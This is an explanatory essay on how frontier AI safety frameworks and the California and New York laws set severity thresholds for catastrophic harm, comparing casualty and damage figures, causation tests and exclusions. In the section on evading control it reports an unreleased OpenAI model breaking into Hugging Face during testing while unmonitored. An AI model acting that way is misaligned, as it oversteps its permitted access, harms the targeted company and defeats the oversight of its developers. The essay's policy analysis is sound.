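# How frontier AI safety frameworks define catastrophic harm, and what falls below the definition

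## What a severity threshold does in a frontier safety framework

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. The set of frontier models therefore changes whenever a stronger one appears. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the commitments companies signed that year, defines a frontier system by ability, as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models. California's law uses computing power instead and covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger, since better methods can produce a risky model with less of it.

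A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of frontier AI models publishes how it will assess and limit the gravest risks from them. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. California and New York law uses the term "frontier AI framework". A framework covers only part of a developer's safety work. It adds stricter precautions for a short list of dangers, which the developer chooses largely by a severity threshold, a size of harm usually stated in deaths or dollars. If a danger could not plausibly cause that much harm, it stays off the list, and the company deals with it, if at all, under its other policies.

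### How the practice spread

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI published a trial version late that year. The practice became widespread through the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, held in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later.

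The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, check whether a model had breached them, and explain how they had chosen them. They promised that in the extreme case they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments set no numerical threshold. A company may define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards or other factors, as long as someone can tell whether a model has crossed them. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reported in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that there was still no standard quantitative definition of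 severity across developers.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices.

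The total has probably not changed much since. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The index lists no published framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (the newer name of Zhipu), and it recommends that Mistral publish a full one. The other five were already among METR's twelve. Twelve therefore remains the best count available, though a sample of nine could easily miss a company that has since published its first framework. The documents change faster than the list of companies. Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 in METR's review and has since reached version 3.4, the ninth version in three years according to METR's *Published company policies*.

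### From a definition of harm to a required safeguard

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is a convenient example because it sets out the whole sequence of steps in one document. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*), but no replacement appears to be public yet.

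OpenAI starts by deciding what to track. By severe harm it means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It then tracks an area of capability most closely if the risk from it meets five criteria:

1. There is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the abilities that matter on that path.
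3. The harm at the end of a plausible path is large enough to count as severe.
4. The outcome is new, in that nobody could bring it about at that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

Three areas qualified in the 2025 version: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself). OpenAI put some other areas, such as help with nuclear and radiological weapons, in a second group for further study. Size is only one of the five conditions, so a harm can be big enough and still not qualify, for example because it builds up slowly and leaves time for a remedy.

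The second step is threat modelling, a technique developers borrowed from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts work out who might use a model to cause severe harm, and how. They can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask where a model would help. They can also start from what models can do and work out how people could misuse those capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum recommends both approaches, using tools such as expert surveys, forecasting studies and tabletop exercises. A finished threat model is quite specific. One of Meta's scenarios involves small cells of people with low or moderate skill who can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. The routes to harm that METR found most often across the twelve frameworks involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

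Each route then gets a capability threshold, the level of ability that would make the route a real possibility. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along a given route. OpenAI sets two levels in each area, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Critical" is the level at which a model opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

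Testers look for a specific ability, described in wording that no longer mentions deaths or dollars. They try to draw out the most that the model can do, since a careless test would understate it. Some tests are sets of questions on laboratory biology. Others are uplift trials, in which researchers measure how much access to a model helps novices with a task. Anthropic used both kinds on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, and also tested how well the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen.

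A model that reaches a threshold needs safeguards. At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls during development and protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, and commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate ones. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends what to require. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. The definition of severe harm affects what OpenAI tests for, and also whether it judges the safeguards adequate, because they have to reduce the risk of harm on that scale.

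OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in late summer 2026 shows the later steps in practice. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. It based this conclusion on test results and expert judgement, without needing a catastrophe to occur first. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems, without a human directing every step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards.

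Other companies vary widely in how closely they follow this order. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in seven. Cohere and Nvidia do not limit their frameworks to catastrophic harm; Cohere's list includes malware and unlawful discrimination. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a separate assessment of twelve companies, was harsher. It found that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will decide, or to establish later whether it kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. The sequence is best read as a description of how a framework is designed, not of how far a given developer is bound by it.

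### Severity, capability and risk thresholds

People often use "threshold" for three different things. A severity threshold is an amount of harm, such as thousands of deaths. A capability threshold is a level of model ability. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold combines an amount of harm with a probability. Aviation regulators use one when they set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

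If *H* is the harm that a model might cause over some period and *S* is the severity threshold, a scenario meets the threshold when *H* could plausibly reach *S*. A risk threshold adds a limit *p* and requires that the probability of *H* ≥ *S* stay below *p*. A capability threshold is a proxy that contains neither *S* nor *p*, and it is only as good as the threat model that connects the capability to the harm.

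Developers mostly rely on the stand-in because they cannot yet estimate the probability confidently. Unlike aviation, which has empirical data and well-understood ways of failing, frontier AI has little history of large accidents, and new models may fail in new ways. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that risk thresholds are most directly linked to effects on society, but regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise until better estimates exist. But a severity threshold on its own gives the same result for a scenario with a one-in-ten chance as for one with a one-in-a-million chance, as long as both are credible. It also gives no weight to a near-certain harm that falls slightly short of *S*.

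### Harm that has not happened yet

Developers apply a severity threshold before release to the harm they forecast a model could cause or help someone else cause, mainly so that they can act before anybody is hurt. OpenAI notes in a footnote to its framework that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new deployments may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. Because the harm is a forecast, the "if-then" form appeals to developers. It lets them decide in advance what they will do if a model shows a given ability, without first agreeing on how likely the disaster is.

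It also means that actual injuries have no obvious place in the sequence. A test result normally triggers the safeguards, and the tests cover only the routes that the threat modellers thought of. If a released model turned out to have contributed to a great many injuries, the developer could revise a threat model or add a new area to its list, and some developers do repeat their evaluations after release.

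Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but laws are starting to require them. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish one since 1 January 2026 (The National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows in January 2027. SB 53 takes the same order as the developers' own frameworks. It first defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, then requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. Some companies now keep two documents as a result. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California and European Union requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

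Several developers judge a new model by the risk it adds to what other available tools already make possible. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep", in which each new model adds too little risk to count but the total keeps growing. Harm can accumulate in the same way. A severity threshold clearly covers an attack that kills five thousand people in a day. But if a model plays some part in five thousand separate deaths across a continent over a year, there may be no single event for a threat modeller to describe and no one ability for a tester to look for. These frameworks and laws may therefore miss harm that is large only in total.

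## The casualty and damage figures and how large an event they describe

The companies and the states set very different thresholds for catastrophic harm. OpenAI's main definition starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California and New York start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's thresholds are 40 times higher for casualties and 200 times higher for damage.

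### The companies' figures

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of the devastation it referred to. Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause the same amount of economic damage, or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". Version 2, in April 2025, kept the dollar figure but changed "many individuals" to "thousands of people" and renamed the concept severe harm.

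Read literally, that revision narrowed the definition, since fifty people are many individuals but not thousands. OpenAI may always have meant thousands, given the damage figure it set beside "many individuals". The only reason it gives in version 2 is that a high bar ensures the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". That supports having a high bar but doesn't explain why it should be thousands of deaths rather than hundreds.

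Anthropic's 2023 wording shows where these numbers came from, but it may not reflect the company's present policy. Anthropic (2026) calls version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, a comprehensive rewrite, and the company has amended it several times since. Some of the policy's thresholds are not based on casualties. The AI research threshold, as clarified in version 3.1, concerns AI doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace would take one year.

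Meta describes catastrophic harm in words rather than figures. The second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines an outcome as catastrophic if its effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. The cybersecurity outcomes involve "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", with no figure for either, and the biological and chemical ones involve "medium-impact" or "high-impact" weapons. For loss of control, Meta lists failures of the means of control, such as losing the ability to monitor an AI system in operation, and assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow. It doesn't describe a quantity of harm for these failures.

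Meta's lack of a figure matters because Meta and OpenAI otherwise select risks in much the same way. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier version of Meta's framework informed its five criteria, and four of them closely match Meta's current list. But in one of Meta's cyber scenarios, a company is held to ransom or has its critical intellectual property stolen. A loss of a few hundred million dollars would be significant to most companies but a tiny fraction of OpenAI's figure. Meta may therefore be covering much smaller events than OpenAI, but nobody outside the company can tell without a number.

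### The figures in law

California's legislature first tried to quantify AI catastrophe in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered "mass casualties", without giving a number, and at least $500 million in damage, for instance from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The July 2025 version of its successor, SB 53, set the casualty figure at 100. Legislators cut this to 50 before passing the bill, and the final law set the damage figure at $1 billion.

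New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The March 2026 amendment lowered the casualty figure to 50, matching California's. Governor Kathy Hochul had presented her agreement with legislators as building on California's law to create a common standard, which explains why New York copied the number. It doesn't explain why California chose 50, and no reason appears in the text of SB 53.

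| Document | Date | People | Money | Key wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | September 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Offered as examples of "large-scale devastation" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 | No figure | Hundreds of billions of dollars | "severe harm or death of many individuals" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | April 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" |
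| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Version 2 | No figure | No figure | "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | No figure | At least $500 million | "mass casualties" |
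| California SB 53, earlier version | July 2025 | 100 | $1 billion | Casualty figure later halved |
| California SB 53, final | September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Casualty figure matches California's |

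### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework keeps the higher figures, but its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Confusingly, OpenAI calls these risks of "severe harm", a phrase that means thousands of casualties in the Preparedness Framework.

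OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ. It says the Preparedness Framework reflects its own evolving approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. That may well be true of the safeguards, but the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, counts only larger harms than the Governance Framework does. An attack that killed 300 people would be well above the Governance Framework's figure but well below the Preparedness Framework's.

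The Governance Framework's definition also omits the statute's "serious injury". This could matter for an event like the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people, by the usual count, and severely injured about 50 more. The attack falls far short of the California figure on deaths alone, but probably exceeds it when serious injuries are counted. The omission is unlikely to change OpenAI's legal position, because OpenAI also states that the document covers catastrophic risks as California law defines them, and the definition introduces the 50 deaths with the word "including". It could still mislead staff who work from the short definition.

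These different figures do not lead to different capability thresholds, even though it presumably takes less help to kill 51 people than 2,000. For biology and chemistry, the second of the Governance Framework's three tiers repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold almost word for word, and the third repeats Critical. The top cybersecurity tier is also the Critical threshold under a different name.

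OpenAI's existing thresholds may already have been cautious enough to catch a 50-death event. The High threshold for biology and chemistry lends some support to that view, because it concerns novices making known weapons, and many such attacks would kill far fewer than thousands. Or OpenAI may have carried its old thresholds over without recalibrating them to the legal figure. It is hard to tell which is right, because neither document explains how the company got from a number of deaths to a level of ability. Either way, the choice between 50 and 2,000 seems to make less difference to what OpenAI tests for than one would expect from the gap between the two figures.

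OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework and may not keep the higher definition. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes changes to monitoring, alignment work and the isolation of the company's research systems, but proposes no new definition of severe harm. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 include no new version of the framework, so the April 2025 definition seems to be the current one.

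### The implied price of a life

A definition that sets a number of deaths beside a sum of money implies a dollar value for each death. The California and New York laws use 50 people and $1 billion, which comes to $20 million per person. OpenAI's definition of severe harm uses ranges. If they start at 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, the value is $100 million per death, and it is the same if they start at 1,000 deaths and $100 billion.

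These figures can be compared with the value of a statistical life, which US regulators base on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's value for 2024 is $13.7 million. At that value, 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, or $13.7 million in total to prevent one expected death.

| Definition | Implied dollars per death | Multiple of $13.7 million |
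|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed, and SB 53 in July 2025 | $10 million | 0.7 |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act now | $20 million | 1.5 |
| OpenAI's severe harm | $100 million | 7.3 |

Both states' implied values per life are close to the Department's. Legislators halved the casualty figure but kept the damage figure the same, which doubled the implied value from somewhat below the Department's to somewhat above it. OpenAI's definition departs much further from that value. At $13.7 million per life, 2,000 deaths are equivalent to about $27 billion, but a purely economic disaster has to reach $200 billion to count, which is equivalent to roughly 14,600 deaths.

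I would not read much moral intent into this ratio, since the drafters may have picked round numbers without doing the division. A company could also reasonably set a higher threshold for economic damage because insurers and governments can replace lost property but not people. The calculation still shows that OpenAI's definition is far more sensitive to deaths than to economic damage.

Both laws count a serious injury the same as a death, which is harder to reconcile with the official method. The Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as serious at about a tenth of a life, and a critical one at about six tenths. The laws don't have to use the same medical categories, but an incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths could qualify while one with 40 deaths did not, even though the Department's method would put a much higher cost on the 40 deaths.

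Casualties and property damage also cannot be combined to meet the definition. An attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both thresholds and so outside the definition. Its total cost would be $1.8 billion at the value the laws imply for each life, $20 million.

### Past disasters measured against the figures

The past events below give a better sense of scale. None involved a frontier model, so the comparison is only of size. The laws also limit which causes and losses count, and much of the damage in the three computer failures was lost business, which may not qualify as property damage.

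NotPetya was destructive malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft had direct losses of $5.4 billion, so the worldwide total was higher. A 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover halted its production for weeks and cost the British economy about £1.9 billion, or $2.5 billion, according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit.

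The other two events each killed thousands of people. The government of Madhya Pradesh confirmed 3,787 deaths from the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and other estimates are far higher. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed 2,977 people, not counting the hijackers.

| Event | Size | Above the states' figures? | Above OpenAI's severe harm figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Yes, if the losses count | No |
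| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | At least $5.4 billion | Yes, if the losses count | No |
| Jaguar Land Rover attack, 2025 | About $2.5 billion | Yes, if the losses count | No |
| Bhopal, 1984 | At least 3,787 deaths | Yes | Yes |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | 2,977 deaths | Yes | Yes |

NotPetya is often described as the most costly cyberattack in history, but it would have had to cause 20 times as much damage to reach $200 billion. The Jaguar Land Rover attack would have had to cause 80 times as much. Losses on that scale have come from events like Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami, for which the World Bank estimated damage of up to $235 billion. OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity as a source of severe harm, which is consistent with its criteria because they require a plausible route to an outcome that was not achievable before. No past cyberattack has caused losses close to $200 billion,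 so the company's economic figure for cyber risk rests on forecasts.

Many events that most people would call disasters fall between the two sets of figures. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people. The collision of a passenger jet and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 killed 67, which is above the present casualty figure in both states but below the 100 that their legislators first considered.

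The British government offers another yardstick in its National Risk Register, a public assessment of the emergencies that could hit the United Kingdom. The register grades impact on five levels, from minor to catastrophic, using several measures:

| Level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
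| Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

On this scale, California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk begin at the middle level, since 51 deaths or $1 billion in damage (roughly £750 million) would each be moderate. OpenAI's figures are both in the top band. Two thousand deaths is about twice the band's minimum death toll, and $200 billion (about £150 billion) is some 15 times its minimum economic cost. The British scale is for a single country of about 69 million people, whereas OpenAI's definition has no geographical limit, so a disaster spread across several countries could meet OpenAI's figure without being catastrophic on the British scale in any one of them.

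## Which causes and kinds of damage count

A disaster that exceeds every numerical threshold in these definitions can still fall outside them. The California and New York laws also require a frontier model to have done one of three listed things, and OpenAI and Meta add conditions about how new and how sudden the harm would be. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, but it would probably have fallen outside both state laws even if a frontier model had helped design the truck bomb, because the bomber used a conventional explosive and carried out the attack himself.

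### The conduct listed in the two laws

Both states use the same list. It appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of the 2026 amendment, and in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written days before the legislature passed the bill. The harm has to come from an incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

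1. It gives expert-level help to someone who is making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon.
2. It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including fraud) if a human had committed it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause is the only one aimed mainly at people who misuse a model. It covers help with making or releasing a weapon. "Expert-level" has no definition, but presumably excludes help a student could get from a textbook. The list does not include guns, ordinary explosives or armed drones, regardless of how many people they kill.

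Under the clause on cyberattacks and crimes, by contrast, meaningful human involvement excludes an event. Suppose the Russian military hackers behind NotPetya had used a frontier model to write the malware, but had chosen the targets and launched the attack themselves. The damage would have been far above the states' figure, but the attack would not have counted under this clause because people supervised the model throughout. It is less clear whether the clause covers a hacker who gives a model a goal and leaves it to run, because the laws do not define "meaningful" oversight. More attacks will probably qualify as models need less direction.

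The listed crimes are also difficult to apply to a model. Murder normally requires intent to kill or extreme recklessness about human life, and theft requires intent to take what belongs to someone else, but the laws contain no rule for deciding what a model intended.

Evading control does not have to involve a weapon or a crime. For example, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. The article adds that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The break-in looks like both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from control, which the definition covers. But nothing reported about it suggests more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the harm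 is too small to count.

### What the laws exclude

Several of the exclusions resulted from lobbying. Two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce and others opposed it unless it was amended. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists three exemptions among the changes made in response to such concerns: publicly available information, lawful activity of the federal government, and losses in the value of company shares. New York's law includes the same three exemptions.

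The most important exemption is for public information. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people can find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model, the laws' term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A developer therefore cannot claim this exemption by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This removes one source of the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

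The exemption also covers only information, so it would not apply if a model carried out a well-documented type of cyberattack by itself. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a model collects scattered public facts about a pathogen, puts them in order and corrects a novice's mistakes, because the combination may not exist anywhere in similar form, even though every fact may be public.

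The federal exemption would cover a lawful military operation that used a frontier model, but not the same operation by a foreign government. The exemption for equity can keep an incident below the $1 billion threshold. If a cyberattack destroyed $600 million worth of a company's data and its shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $600 million would count.

Both laws also exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed to it. The main definition already requires a material contribution, so this exclusion seems to do little more than reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products.

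### Property damage and economic damage

The laws count damage to or loss of property. The New York State Senate's text defines property as tangible or intangible, which should cover buildings, stolen money, destroyed data and probably trade secrets. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts economic damage, which is broader and also includes idle factories, lost wages and recessions.

Whether a definition counts all losses or only losses of property could determine if an attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 meets the $1 billion threshold. Much of that attack's $2.5 billion cost was lost production. If a court did not treat lost production as lost property, the damage that counts could fall below $1 billion. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to "property damages or losses", which could mean losses of property or losses of any kind.

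New York and OpenAI both measure harm only in casualties and financial loss, so a manipulated election or a mass loss of privacy could count only if it led to one of these. Whether psychological harm counts is unclear, because New York's text doesn't define "serious injury" and OpenAI doesn't define "grave injury".

### OpenAI's five criteria and slow harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework filters risks by five criteria rather than by a list of conduct, and a risk has to meet all five. The middle column below quotes version 2.

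| Criterion | Wording in version 2 | Would a slow or widely spread harm meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm" | Often, if researchers understand how the harm comes about |
| Measurable | Evaluations must "closely track the potential for the severe harm" | Doubtful, because the total depends on how many people use a model and what they do with it |
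| Severe | "a plausible threat model within the capability area that would create severe harm" | Possibly, if the total reaches thousands of people |
| Net new | "The outcome cannot currently be realized as described" without frontier AI, for example with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful, because many such harms already exist in some form |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harms are "immediately felt" or "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate" | Usually not |

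The last criterion, that the harm be irremediable, is the main obstacle because it applies to the outcome as a whole. Although nobody can reverse a death, if 5,000 deaths build up over a year, the company could in principle fix or withdraw the model after the first few hundred. Meta, which has the same criterion, says explicitly that harms that "unfold gradually" or that people can partly remedy are still serious, but it deals with them through other processes.

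This is reasonable because safeguards before release are most valuable when the harm can't be corrected later, and a company can correct many slower problems as they appear. But the argument assumes that somebody notices those problems. A small increase in deaths from common illnesses could continue for a long time before anyone connected it to a model, and by then a remedy would come too late for most of the victims.

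Neither company applies the criteria as strictly as the wording suggests. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because faster AI research could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", but it doesn't describe a particular event that would kill thousands. Its High threshold for cybersecurity is based partly on the risk that existing kinds of attack will become more frequent, which is a concern about many incidents rather than one.

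Meta goes further and includes large losses through "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams" among its catastrophic outcomes. One example is pig butchering, in which a scammer spends weeks winning a victim's trust before taking their savings. These losses are gradual and fall on many separate people, so Meta does not exclude a harm just because it is spread out. Scams probably count when most slow harms don't because criminals commit them and they depend on abilities that testers can look for, such as running tens of thousands of realistic accounts with little human help.

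OpenAI is rewriting its framework and may change its criteria. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the reason is that models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds the company originally imagined. That is a reason to revise the safeguards at the top of the scale, but not an obvious reason to include slower harms.

### The removal of persuasion

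OpenAI once tracked persuasion, a risk that works mainly through many small effects. Under the 2023 version of its framework, a model would have reached the Critical level if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described the company as no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That describes the framework fairly, although OpenAI did not claim that the problem had gone away.

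OpenAI gave two reasons for excluding persuasion risks. The first was that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work with C2PA, a group that develops standards for recording where digital content came from, and to its support for state laws on the same subject. The second was that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", though OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria they failed to meet.

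OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says the company would replace the category with its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI developers closely, objected strongly. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argued that OpenAI must still prepare for what its own models might do. He quoted the old Critical threshold for persuasion to show how serious the danger could be. He had liked the original framework partly because it had a persuasion category, which other companies' frameworks lacked.

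Mowshowitz's best point is that OpenAI did not even make persuasion a Research Category. These categories cover capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Failing the criteria therefore explains why persuasion is no longer a tracked category, but not why it isn't a Research Category. To justify leaving it out, OpenAI would have to show that persuasion could not contribute to severe harm, or that its other policies are enough. Records of an image's origin would also do little to protect someone whom a chatbot gradually misleads in private conversation.

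In OpenAI's favour, the results of a persuasiveness test are difficult to convert into a number of deaths or dollars lost. Monitoring accounts for influence operations may also catch more real misuse than a laboratory test would. The framework still partly covers persuasion, because long-range autonomy, one of the Research Categories, includes the ability to deceive people when an attack requires it.

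In May 2026, OpenAI brought back a version of the risk by listing "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and influence operations, in its Frontier Governance Framework alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. The framework sets three tiers of model capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, so a test result cannot trigger stronger safeguards in the way it can for cyberattacks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

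According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI also revised its Model Spec in October 2026. It now lists human agency as one of five core values and calls for models to help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. The Model Spec therefore describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and does not replace a threshold.

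### How much of the cause a model has to be

The definitions also require a causal link between the model and the harm, but they differ in how direct it must be. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, referred to devastation "directly caused" by an AI model. Taken literally, that would exclude an attack by a terrorist who used a model's instructions to make a weapon, since the terrorist would be the direct cause. Anthropic almost certainly did not mean this, because help with biological weapons was one of its main concerns.

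Meta's main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, its term for a path that may be enough to cause a catastrophe. This test is easier to apply before release, because testers can measure how much a model helps with the steps of a scenario without waiting for harm to occur. Meta uses a stricter test, "uniquely enable", for one of the two ways a model can reach Meta's critical threshold.

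Under the California and New York laws, a developer's work on a model, or its use or release of the model, must "materially contribute" to the deaths, injuries or property losses. Neither law defines the phrase. In ordinary use, a material contribution need not be the only or main cause, so this is probably the loosest of the three tests.

All three are easier to apply to a weapon than to a small increase in risk for each of many people. If a novice could not have made a nerve agent without a model, the model's part in the attack is clear. A model's part is less clear if 50 million people consult it about their symptoms in a year and its mistakes raise each person's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. Those mistakes would cause 5,000 extra deaths, on top of perhaps 50,000 people (1 in 1,000) who would have died of the same conditions anyway.

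The total is then 55,000 deaths, and the model accounts for 5,000 of them, or about 9 per cent. In general, if *b* is the risk that people already faced and *d* is the increase due to the model, the model's share is *d* ÷ (*b* + *d*). The odds are ten to one that any particular death would have happened without the model. An investigator who asked of each death whether the model was probably responsible could therefore answer no in all 55,000 cases and miss the 5,000 that it caused.

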